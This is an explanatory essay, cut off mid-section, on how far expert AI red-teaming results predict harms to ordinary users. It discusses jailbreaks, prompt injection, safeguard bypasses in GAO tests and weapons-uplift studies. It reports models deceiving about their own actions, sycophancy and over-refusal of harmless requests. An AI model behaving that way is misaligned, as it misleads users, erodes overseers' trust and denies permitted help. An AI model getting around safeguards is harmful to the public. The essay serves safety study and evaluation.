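# How safety findings from expert red-teamers transfer to ordinary users

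## What expert testers do and what it means for a finding to transfer

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its makers can find and fix the failures. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term for teams that modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. Computer security adopted the term, and red teaming is now a standard step before an AI company releases a model. An expert red-teamer is someone a company picks for skill in attacking AI systems, or for knowledge of a field such as biology, security or psychiatry. An ordinary user uses the released product for their own purposes, has no training in testing it, and usually doesn't consider that it might fail.

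A few hundred experts test a model before release, and then hundreds of millions of ordinary people may use it. Transfer is the degree to which the experts' results hold for those users. It has to be a degree rather than a yes or no because experts can show that a failure is possible without showing how often it will happen or whom it will hurt.

### Who the testers are

OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its major releases since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Company staff first decide which risks matter most for the model, then look for testers suited to those risks. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science and cybersecurity, while those for the image generator DALL-E 3 were misleading and biased images. OpenAI considers testers' profession, age, education, country and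 languages. Some testers come from academic groups or testing firms, and OpenAI has also recruited domain experts by open call.

Testers' findings depend a good deal on what the company gives them. They can use an early version without safety measures to learn what the model can do, but the public will never use that version. A near-final version has most of the safeguards. Only the live product has all of them, including monitoring and enforcement on real accounts, and by then the public has it too. Instructions also vary. Testers may explore as they like in an open-ended search, while in a structured one they get a list of subjects and imagined attackers. They record each finding as a prompt and a reply, or a whole conversation, with a category, a severity rating and notes on how they found it.

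So red teaming mostly yields annotated examples that were not randomly sampled. The testers' choices also shape later automated tests, because OpenAI reuses their prompts as seeds. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from the ones the testers had written.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the model, reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, or roughly twelve hours each. Twenty-five of them had backgrounds in defence, intelligence or law enforcement and tried to get the model to help plan violent attacks. Two other groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, hiding hostile instructions in a web page or e-mail that the model will read. They reported 47 findings, which amounted to ten notable issues.

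Not everyone means this by "red teaming", so the term tells readers little without details of the exercise. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six public cases and 104 research papers in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found no agreement on the purpose of red teaming, who should do it, what they should test or what should happen afterwards. Some teams consisted of hand-picked specialists, others of crowdworkers or people attending a live event, and others of language models set to attack language models. Crowd testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two of the expert efforts lasted six or seven months. Crowd testers in a hurry kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce, so the harder ones may have gone untested. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to hold the model back.

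Much testing also relies on ready-made collections of hostile prompts, which are made by a still narrower group. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse such collections. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 19 worked only with single turns, meaning one prompt and one reply. The interviewers noticed that participants often left the question "risk for whom" unaddressed, assessing harm to a generic user without considering teenagers or the elderly in particular. Only three of the 22 came from industry, so these findings may be a poor guide to practice inside large companies. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, include long simulated conversations about mental health that adapt to the model's replies.

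Much of the volume of red-teaming is now automated. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's refusals). A search that size can make a great many attempts, but the added volume doesn't make them any more like a person asking about chest pain.

### Who the users are

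Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, distinguishes how easily a normal user can reach harmful content from how easily a bad actor can. It also acknowledges that a controlled exercise does not fully replicate real use.

Expert testers differ from ordinary users most obviously in skill, since they know many ways to rephrase a refused request and most people don't. But the difference in goals may matter more. Testers are trying to get bad output, and once they have it they record it and move on. Users want help and aren't watching for failure, so they may trust a bad answer too much and act on it. Users can also return to the same chatbot every evening for a year, while a tester spends hours or weeks. And some users are in situations that testers only act out, such as being a suicidal teenager.

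Ordinary users also far outnumber testers. If a product has 100 million users, 400 testers is one for every 250,000 users, and 300,000 users typing for one minute each spend as much time on it as the testers did in the whole 5,000-hour campaign.

Some of this is exaggerated. Experts also use chatbots for ordinary work, and many amateurs try to break them. Two of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed took up the subject after seeing users in online forums share ways to get around the safeguards. Companies also make some effort to look at ordinary use before release. Lama Ahmad, who leads outside assessments at OpenAI, has described red teaming as covering unintentional failures in normal interactions as well as misuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real tasks before that model came out. But these partners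 knew they had an unreleased model, and they weren't chosen as a sample of the public.

### Possible, frequent, harmful

If a tester gets a chatbot to do something bad, one reproducible example is enough to show that the behaviour is possible, even if the tester knows nothing about the chatbot's users. How often the behaviour will occur is a question of prevalence, the share of real messages, conversations or users in which it appears. Prevalence differs from the elicitation rate, the share of attempts in which a given testing procedure produces the behaviour, because the elicitation rate depends on the procedure as much as on the model. The harm the behaviour will do depends on what happens in people's lives after they read the reply.

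The GPT-5 system card gives an example of a behavior that red-teamers' tests provoked and that also appeared in ordinary use, but much less often. OpenAI ran three tests designed to provoke deception, which it defined as a reply that misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned. The tests used coding tasks that were impossible to complete, browsing tasks with broken tools, and questions about images that had been removed. An earlier model, o3, gave deceptive replies in 47%, 61% and 87% of cases respectively. OpenAI then ran an automated monitor over o3's reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use, and it flagged about 4.8% of responses. The tests and the monitor measure deception differently, and the monitor makes mistakes. On OpenAI's own validation data, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases, but errors of that size are far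 too small to explain the gap.

The tests correctly showed the direction of the change. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking, was less deceptive on all three, by factors of roughly three, five and a half, and ten. In the representative conversations, the deception rate also fell, by a factor of a little over two, to 2.1%. As a forecast of that improvement, the tenfold drop on the missing-image test would have been about four times too large.

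The frequency of a behavior can carry over much better than that and still leave the harm unknown. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the main GPT-5 model's score for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The results were probably close because the test messages resembled real ones. But neither figure measures how flattery affects users, since praise for a bad poem and praise for a plan to stop taking one's medication both count as sycophancy.

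A jailbreak can succeed without enabling harm. One practitioner whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed said that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem". For example, a model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with inaccurate or fictional ones. Other people may well be able to repeat the jailbreak, but such instructions won't produce a working bomb.

### From a test result to a number of people

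To get from a finding to a number of people, one needs something like this:

**expected cases = number of users × chance that a user is in the relevant situation × chance of a bad reply in that situation × chance that the reply harms that user**

In this example, a chatbot's users sometimes ask about combining two medicines that are dangerous together. The values below are invented and cover one month.

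| Factor | Invented value | People remaining | What expert testing observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 100,000,000 | Nothing; the company's own records give this |
| Chance of being in the situation | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | That the situation could arise, but not how commonly |
| Chance of a bad reply there | 2 in 100 | 2,000 | A rate, but for the testers' prompts |
| Chance that the reply harms the user | 5 in 100 | 100 | Experts' opinion of how bad the reply is |

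The estimate is 100 people a month. Expert testing bears directly on only the third factor, and it measures something slightly different from that factor. If testers who push hard get a bad reply in 40% of their attempts, and someone uses that figure in the formula instead of 2%, the estimate becomes 2,000 people a month, which is twenty times too high.

Experts can offer judgement on the fourth factor. The 25 attack-planning testers compared replies from gpt-5-thinking and o3 without knowing which model wrote which, and rated gpt-5-thinking's as safer 65% of the time. These ratings are useful as informed opinions about the text, but they don't estimate how likely a reader would be to carry anything out.

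Each chance must be measured among the people who remain from the line above. If researchers measured harm in healthy volunteers and found 1 in 100, but the true figure among people taking both medicines was 5 in 100, they would understate the total fivefold, however careful the measurement. People in a dangerous situation are often the ones a bad reply hurts most.

The second is that the formula uses the number of people, while a tester's failure rate is per attempt, so even an accurate rate can mislead if nobody knows how often people come back. Suppose each of those 100,000 users brings up the medicines in ten separate conversations during the month, with a 2% chance of a bad reply each time. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With the same 5% chance of harm for anyone who gets one, the total rises from 100 people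 to about 900. The chances probably aren't independent, since a user who phrases the question badly once is likely to do so again, and that would lower the total.

### Wrong in both directions

Findings can fail to transfer because tests turn up failures that hardly ever occur in ordinary use. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra around cases that existing models handled poorly, and it states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The same is true of its test of factual errors, which uses conversations that users had already flagged as wrong, and its test of deception in coding, which uses tasks chosen because they tend to provoke dishonesty. In the GPT-5 exercise, Microsoft's red team found that long attacks tailored to the model occasionally succeeded, but they took a lot of effort and the harm in the output was generally moderate.

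Overreacting to such findings can make models so cautious that they refuse harmless requests. Feffer and colleagues point to models that refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

However, a low rate in real use doesn't prove that the testers were wrong to worry. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model would sometimes imitate the user's voice unprompted. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards and a check for this behavior. If the safeguards work, the finding will no longer apply to the product.

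Testing can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a harm. The formula gives one product for each situation users can get into, and the total is the sum of these products, so a situation that no tester thought of adds nothing to the estimate. If nobody had tested the invented chatbot on the two medicines, it would have looked safe on that score, but 100 people a month would still have come to harm. Even testers who try the right situation can miss the failure if it is too rare to show up in the number of attempts they make, or if it needs a long conversation and their tests stop after one reply. In 2025 OpenAI had to roll back a released version of GPT-4o because it had become too sycophantic.

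## Four views of how far expert findings predict mass use

After a failure like the flattering version of GPT-4o, a company could conclude that it used the wrong testers, that its prompts were too unlike real ones, or that no test before release could have shown the problem. The right conclusion matters because time before a release is short, and a week of attacks by specialists leaves less time for other work.

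People who work on testing hold roughly four views of how far experts' results carry over to the public. The ceiling view is that novices are unlikely to get a dangerous result out of a system if skilled attackers can't. The different-harms view is that ordinary use causes its own kinds of harm, which come from who the users are and what they do with the replies. The sampling view is that tests predict badly mainly because their prompts are unrepresentative. The gradual-release view is that people and a system change each other in ways that appear only once the system is in use, so a company should release it in steps and monitor it. Several works that argue for one of these views also rely on another.

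### If experts fail, novices should too

The ceiling view concerns people who set out to misuse a system, such as an amateur who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon. A company can't give a model to real would-be attackers and measure the harm, but it can hire people who are better than an amateur at getting round safeguards. If they fail, the company has some reason to think that the amateur would too.

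The most explicit version is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. This one is for a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help people cause large-scale harm. It focuses on novices who have little or no experience in the relevant field, have less than $30,000 to spend, and work for more than two weeks on trying to cause such harm.

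The developer first has specialists write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how long each of them takes. If a tester does something that would have got a real account banned, the clock adds the time a novice would need to get a new one. The results go into a formula for risk:

**yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × chance that an attempt succeeds**

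The chance of success depends on how long the novice keeps going, and safeguards lower it by slowing the novice down. Suppose a novice can make Q requests a day to a model without safeguards, so that r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time the red team needed to get r requests through. A novice who makes all r requests has the same chance of success as before but takes longer, and many others will have given up by then. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without any AI system, since some novices would succeed anyway.

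To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 novices a year make an attempt, that each needs 200 answers, and that anyone who gets all of them has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, they get ten answers a day, so the 200 answers take 20 days. If half the novices last that long, 50 get all the answers and five succeed. Now suppose that the red-teamers needed half a day per request to get past the safeguards. At that rate, the safeguards add 100 days, for a total of 120. If only two novices last that long, the expected number of successes falls to 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

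The half-day figure comes from experts. Novices should be slower, so fewer of them would persist long enough to succeed, and the expert estimate should be an upper limit on the true risk.

The argument depends on Clymer and colleagues' explicit assumption that individual red-teamers are "more competent on average than individual novice misuse actors", and also well resourced and well motivated. To make this true, the developer they describe hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums when they succeed, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. It gives them at least as much information as a novice could get. It also avoids training the model on their prompts, apart from routine patching of the holes they find, because such training might produce safeguards that stop only these testers.

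Clymer and other co-authors had set a similar condition a year earlier in *Safety Cases* (2024), which requires a red team that is "sufficiently competitive with users" at finding ways to cause unacceptable outcomes. The paper acknowledges that a red team probably won't find the best scaffolding (software built around a model to help it plan and use tools), so the developer should show a margin of safety, for example by showing that the model fails even at easier versions of the dangerous task.

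AI companies use parts of this reasoning, with reservations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats red teaming as a measure of how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but says more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, includes the concern that a model could help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make chemical or biological weapons. An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to check whether its safeguards would withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. For models that can automate AI research, the 2026 version includes a plan to improve internal red-teaming until it finds more potential jailbreaks than all the participants combined in the company's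 bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. This is a harder test than the one Clymer and colleagues set, because it compares the company's testers with a crowd instead of with one novice at a time. Anthropic also writes that it can't give guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers".

In OpenAI's paper on external red teaming, Ahmad and colleagues give the practice four purposes: finding new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding specialist knowledge and getting an independent assessment. They write that red teaming is "not a panacea" and make no claim about an upper limit.

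The comparison with a crowd matters because users share what they find. If one person publishes a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any request, E(r) falls almost to zero for everybody. In the invented example, the expected number of successes rises back to five a year, even though no novice has become more skilled. Clymer and colleagues accept this, and their red team keeps working after release, searches the internet for new tricks, and may buy jailbreaks on the black market.

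A failed attack also means little if the attackers weren't trying their best. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, and that results can change with the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. Real testers can also have reasons to hold back. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. One, who worked for an outside testing firm, said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another said that red-teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to attack it in ways the developers expected.

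Even a perfect red team puts an upper limit only on harm that takes effort to extract. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests can do serious damage. The argument does not apply to a user who asks an innocent question, gets a bad answer and believes it.

### Harm without an attacker

Ordinary users can come to harm without getting past any safeguard. One tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues described a survey of older people about AI-driven weather and disaster alerts. He said that an older person who had received one false alert was unlikely to trust the technology again, and that the distrust could become permanent. This could be dangerous if the next alert were true, because the person might ignore it. A tester reading the false alert would see the factual error but not this later danger.

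Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the fullest statement of the different-harms view in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants in red-teaming events and observed three public events. They want evaluators to start from people's everyday experiences of harm, early enough to change the system.

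One of their reasons is that developers don't know what people will use a general-purpose model for. An auditor of algorithms told them, "We do not have a great sense of what the use cases are", which made it hard even to say what would count as a harm. The range of possible prompts and replies is practically unlimited, and nobody knows everything in the training data. Expert testers therefore have to select which uses to test, and they can select only from those they have thought of.

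Singh and colleagues also draw on the study of accidents. Researchers looking into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger studied normal working routines rather than treating the disasters as the failure of a single part. Military and security red teams therefore traditionally examine people and procedures as well as machines, but AI red teams mostly type prompts into a model. A cybersecurity practitioner told Singh and colleagues that a red team is for "the stuff you haven't considered", and complained that much of what companies now call red-teaming is ordinary checking they should have done before release.

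Even ordinary prompts can cause some harms. In Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge that began in July 2023, people looked for harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. Someone who types such a prompt without expecting a harmful picture gets the same result as a tester who was looking for one.

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues at Microsoft Research ask who decides what counts as harm. They compare red-teaming with the early years of content moderation on social media, when platforms asked their own engineers and employees to judge what was harmful. The working rule was roughly that if a post made you feel bad, you took it down. Staff who didn't resemble the users often underestimated the harm faced by women, racial and ethnic minorities, and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. A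 red team drawn from a similar group could do the same, and a test that found no problems would then partly reflect what its members find easy to notice. Gillespie and colleagues describe the paper as an essay rather than an empirical study, so the comparison shows how testing might go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does.

Interviews by Ren and colleagues give some idea of how this happens inside organisations. Eleven interviewees said that testing began only after the software was built, and four said that it sometimes came just before release. By then, changing the design in response to a finding is expensive and unwelcome. Few interviewees used any research on users to decide what to test. Asked whom they were protecting, one said gullible people, another said teenagers whose mental state the system might affect, and a third said "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform.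 One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether a government chatbot would repeat them, a method that misses harmful responses containing none of those terms.

Bringing in specialists did not always help. An engineer on a therapy chatbot said that psychologists had advised the team and that their questionnaires were sound in themselves. But users were often confused or dissatisfied when the questionnaires came from an AI, and long ones made some users impatient or anxious, so the team had to shorten them. The psychologists knew how patients respond to a clinician, but users responded differently to a chatbot.

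Ren and colleagues conclude that subtle risks to vulnerable users stay invisible until after release. They infer this from interviews and did not compare harms before and after a launch. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and all worked in China, where government keyword lists shape some of the work. The study is better evidence that organisations can leave users out of testing than that every company does.

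### The wrong mix of prompts

People who hold the sampling view can accept nearly all of these complaints and still think the problem is mostly arithmetic. A failure rate is an average over situations, and testers and users meet those situations in very different proportions. In the table's invented example, hard situations, such as a tool breaking halfway through a task, make up 90% of the test but only 2% of real use, and ordinary situations make up the rest.

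| | Failure rate in hard situations | Failure rate in ordinary situations | Overall rate in the test | Overall rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 1% | 36% | 1.8% |
| New model | 20% | 2% | 18% | 2.4% |

The old model's failure rate in the test is about 20 times its rate in real use, although it behaves identically in both. That gap is less worrying than the comparison between models, since tests are known to be harder than ordinary use. The new model fails half as often in the test, but the public would see more failures than before because it does slightly worse in the situations that people are nearly always in. More testing with the same mix of prompts would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion that the new model is safer for the public.

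One view is that tests can predict how often a model will misbehave in mass use if they reflect the proportions of ordinary use. The OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues for this view. It gives three reasons why tests before release may be poor guides to how often a model will misbehave. The tests may cover too few of the uses that could set off bad behaviour. Their prompts are picked or written because they are likely to cause failures. And models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

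Williams and colleagues propose replaying real past conversations through the unreleased model. They argue that once the prompts are representative, finding misbehaviour depends mostly on having enough conversations and a sensitive enough method of detection. Real conversations also contain few signs that a test is under way. Nobody has to imagine a harmful use in advance, because users have already supplied the situations. This would address much of what the auditor told Singh and colleagues about not knowing the use cases.

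The strong form of the sampling view is that representative prompts would close most of the gap between tests and use. Williams and colleagues claim less. They would keep traditional stress tests for rare dangerous situations, since even a large sample of normal traffic may contain none. They also note that their method evaluates one new reply at a time, so it may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other over several turns.

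The argument itself implies two further limits. The conversations come from users of the previous model, and if the new model is good at something the old one couldn't do, people will make requests that don't appear in those records. Even a correct forecast of the replies would not measure the harm they do.

### What only release can show

The gradual-release view is based on the fact that both the users and the system change after testing. Users learn what a chatbot is good for, come to rely on it and share tricks. The company changes the model in response to what users do, and users respond to those changes. None of this has happened before release, so testers can't observe it, however many prompts they run.

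OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment, and has argued since at least 2023 that research and testing can't predict every way people will use or abuse a system. Ahmad and colleagues make the related point that models often change after release, so red-teaming results can go out of date, and a risk that testers found may since have disappeared or grown.

Long before chatbots, software companies relied on outsiders to report faults in their products. Singh and colleagues describe how, from the mid-2000s, companies moved to a "perpetual beta", in which they released products quickly and often and depended on these reports. The open-source movement had a maxim for this approach: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." By the early 2010s, Google and Facebook were paying for such reports.

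The approach protects people only if the company notices trouble and acts before it spreads. Clymer and colleagues try to work out how fast the company must act by simulating a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Novices still need time to complete an attempt, so risk climbs gradually, and with the example values used in the simulation it crosses the acceptable limit after three months. A developer that commits to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within one month would therefore be in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be much too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They call their risk model a toy with very uncertain inputs, so the three-month figure illustrates the reasoning and should not reassure anyone about a real system.

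Gradual release works well only for harms that are small at first, visible in the company's data and reversible. A company can withdraw a model that is too agreeable, but it can't take back instructions that someone has already copied. Damage that happens in users' lives may also not show up in the company's logs.

Gradual release also raises a moral objection, since early users bear risks so that the company can learn. Singh and colleagues ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Supporters can reply that every release exposes somebody, and that starting with a small group exposes fewer people than launching to everyone at once. This is a good reply only if the company really does stop when the early results are bad, rather than launching on schedule regardless.

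### Where the views fit together

These views usually answer different questions, and a company can act on all four. In the case of the invented chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice about combining two medicines, pharmacists on a red team could establish that it gives such advice. A representative sample of conversations could show how often users get it. Someone would have to watch real patients to find out whether they follow it, and a gradual release might show that people ask about medicines more often as they come to trust the chatbot.

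Clymer and colleagues combine the ceiling view with gradual release, since their upper limit holds only while the red team keeps testing the live product. Nubank, a digital bank, combines simulated conversations with evidence from live use. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the bank can run 100 simulated exchanges with a customer-service agent in under ten minutes, fast enough to catch broken versions before customers use them. The simulation does not reach the bank's real systems, and tools that would change something return made-up responses in the right format. Nubank bases the decision to deploy on results from live customers. According to the paper, the simulation is valuable because it helps developers decide what to try, not because it reproduces real use perfectly.

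Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, propose the most complete combination. They distinguish first-order effects, a system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using it. Most current tests measure the first kind. To assess the second, they would first ask the people a system is likely to affect what the problem is and what a good outcome would look like. They would then use three kinds of red teaming, in which experts mount sophisticated attacks, members of the public look for failures and unplanned uses that experts might not think of, and automated tools extend the search.

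Researchers would run field tests alongside the red teams. Hundreds or thousands of people would use the system in a controlled setting, in several sessions over days or weeks. Where possible, researchers would randomly assign them to different versions without telling them which one they had. They would record both what the system wrote and what participants did afterwards. The field tests would measure how widely the failures found by the red teams occur in regular use. They could also reveal problems that only appear with repeated use, which the red teams could then investigate.

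Such a trial would let companies learn some of what they now learn only after release, and from volunteers who have consented. It would still fall short of a release, because it would last a few weeks rather than a year, and people who know they are being studied may be more careful than people alone with a chatbot at night. When Schwartz and colleagues wrote their proposal, the infrastructure to carry it out did not exist. They admit that this kind of work has a reputation for being slow and expensive, and that feedback from thousands of people does not by itself show what a technology does to a society.

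### Where they part

The views conflict when somebody claims that one kind of evidence is enough. A developer who trusts the ceiling may release a model because the red team failed, and a developer who trusts the sample may release it because the forecast rate is low. Someone who takes the different-harms view would object to both decisions. Whether the objection is right depends on matters of fact, which people can investigate:

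1. **Can ordinary users do what expert attackers can?** The ceiling view needs the answer to be no, and to stay no after skilled people have published their methods. If a novice with a copied jailbreak or a helpful model can match an expert, failed attacks by a small team offer much less comfort.

2. **Can experts, or language models that play the part of users, stand in for ordinary users?** Supporters of the different-harms view doubt that either can foresee what people will type and how they will take the reply. If good stand-ins exist, a company could learn cheaply before release much of what it now learns from the public.

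3. **Does expertise protect people from trusting a machine too much?** If it does, trials with experts will make a system look safer than it is for everyone else. If experts are just as easily misled, they are better substitutes for users on this point, but their own verdicts that a reply is harmless deserve less trust.

4. **Do attachment and the effects of flattery build up over weeks?** A harm that needs a month to develop won't appear in an afternoon of attacks or in a sample of single replies, however representative. It would favour long field tests and gradual release. If most of the harm is visible in the first few conversations, the case for waiting is weaker.

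5. **How many tests does it take to see a rare failure?** Both the ceiling view and the sampling view rely on not finding something. How much that is worth depends on the number of attempts, and on how many people will use the product.

6. **How well do past conversations predict a new model's failure rates?** The strong form of the sampling view requires most of the error to go away once the prompts are representative. Large errors that remained would have to come from somewhere else, such as tools that behave differently in the test or users who change their habits.

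7. **What have staged releases revealed that earlier tests missed?** The gradual-release view predicts that there will be such discoveries. For it to be a safety measure as well as a way of learning, companies must also have made them while the group of users was still small, and then changed course.

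## Whether ordinary users can do what expert attackers can

The ceiling view holds only if novices do worse than experts at deliberate misuse. Whether they do depends on which of two steps is involved. Someone who wants to do harm with a chatbot must first get an answer that the company meant to withhold, then use it to carry out the harmful task. A published jailbreak gets anyone who can paste text through the first step, at least until the company blocks it. The second step can require hands-on skills that a jailbreak doesn't provide, such as a steady hand or the ability to tell whether a dish of cells is healthy.

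Whether novices can get the answers from a model matters even when the task itself is hard to carry out. In the earlier invented example of 100 novices a year, a published jailbreak raised the expected number of successes from 0.2 to 5, although nine in ten of the people who got all the answers still failed at the task.

### Getting the answer

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 exercises that Microsoft's red team ran between 2021 and October 2024. Academic researchers have put a lot of work into attacks that use a model's internal calculations to compute a hostile prompt. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. The Microsoft team found that simple methods often worked just as well, and sometimes better. Handwritten jailbreaks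 also circulate much more widely on online forums than computed ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues judged that most models took little effort to jailbreak, and they think this is why real attackers seldom use more demanding methods.

These professionals are describing what works for people like them, and a prompt that is simple to use can still be hard to think of. Novices can largely avoid that difficulty because they only need to find the prompt on the forums.

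A contest at Penn State University gives some idea of what people come up with on their own. For three weeks in autumn 2023, the university offered students and staff prizes of up to $1,000 for getting a biased answer from any public AI tool. Fifty-two people entered 75 prompts, most of which they had tried on ChatGPT. In *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (2025), Guo, Venkit and colleagues reran 66 of the prompts on nine language models and counted 53 as reproducible. Some entries were ordinary requests, such as one for ten love stories, which produced no gay couples.

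The university's press release, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, overstates these findings. Guo and colleagues compared the kinds of strategy that entrants used with those that experts had published, but did not measure whose prompts worked more often. They also set a low bar for "reproducible". A prompt that asked for a piece of writing passed if any of the nine models produced even one biased reply. A prompt that posed a choice between two options passed if any model favoured one of them in more than 70% of 20 runs. If the models had chosen between the options at random with equal probability, nearly a third of those prompts would have passed. The entrants also weren't much like the general public, since six of the nine whom Guo and colleagues interviewed worked or studied in computing or a related field.

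The contest is better evidence that people outside a red team know different things. One entrant with a master's degree in religious studies questioned the model on that subject, where they could easily spot a shallow or one-sided answer. According to the press release, the winning entry showed that models consistently rated a person with clear skin as more trustworthy than one with acne. An expert team that found no such bias might not have thought to look for it. But companies guard against help with weapons far more heavily than against bias, so the contest can't show how well amateurs would do at getting that help.

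In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on subjects the chatbots' safeguards cover. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, reports that two of them produced information for a mass-casualty bombing and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards in every case, but the investigators bypassed them with what GAO calls common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of the information was new, but the chatbots compiled in hours what GAO would have expected to take weeks or months.

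*AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the investigators tested each platform only once, so the tests show that these failures were possible but not how often they occur. The companies complained that there was no control group to show whether a search engine would have served as well, according to *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (Raw Story, 2026). That is a fair objection to any claim that the chatbots made an attack easier, but it doesn't affect the finding that publicly known methods got all four products to release what their makers wanted to withhold. Still, government investigators aren't novices, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

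Some chatbots are much easier to misuse. *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a test in which CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened accounts posing as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. Eight of the ten popular chatbots they tried helped plan violent attacks, and two of those did so in nearly every exchange. A strong result for one company's safeguards is therefore weak evidence of what a novice can get by switching to another product.

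None of these exercises compared how many experts and novices got past the same safeguards. Still, the results make it unlikely that novices are limited to attacks they could invent themselves.

### From an answer to a plan

Controlled experiments have examined the second step. They measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with their usual resources, by comparing people who have the system with people who have only the internet. An early uplift study, published by the RAND Corporation in 2024, had 15 red-team groups plan biological attacks, some with an AI system and others with only the internet. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, but it used models from the summer of 2023.

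The largest study of planning comes from Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For all but the nuclear plans, participants needed at least one relevant university-level course, and nobody with a degree in the field could take part. One group used only a search engine. A second had an unnamed, unreleased model from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing whether participants had used the model.

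An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met that standard.

The specialists also rated the quality of the model's instruction, judging it expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones. Yet the model's replies made a material difference to novices' plans in only one of the two fields, even though the two risks would have seemed about equal to anyone who read only the replies. The grades are still opinions about documents, since nobody carried out a plan and doing so would have been unethical.

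Much smaller studies also feed into release decisions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that the developer Reflection ran for its Beam model. Twenty novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A trial of twenty people, one of them a large outlier by the company's own account, can't support that conclusion, because it could easily miss a substantial effect.

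### From a plan to a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Both used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but participants worked at a computer in one trial and at a laboratory bench in the other.

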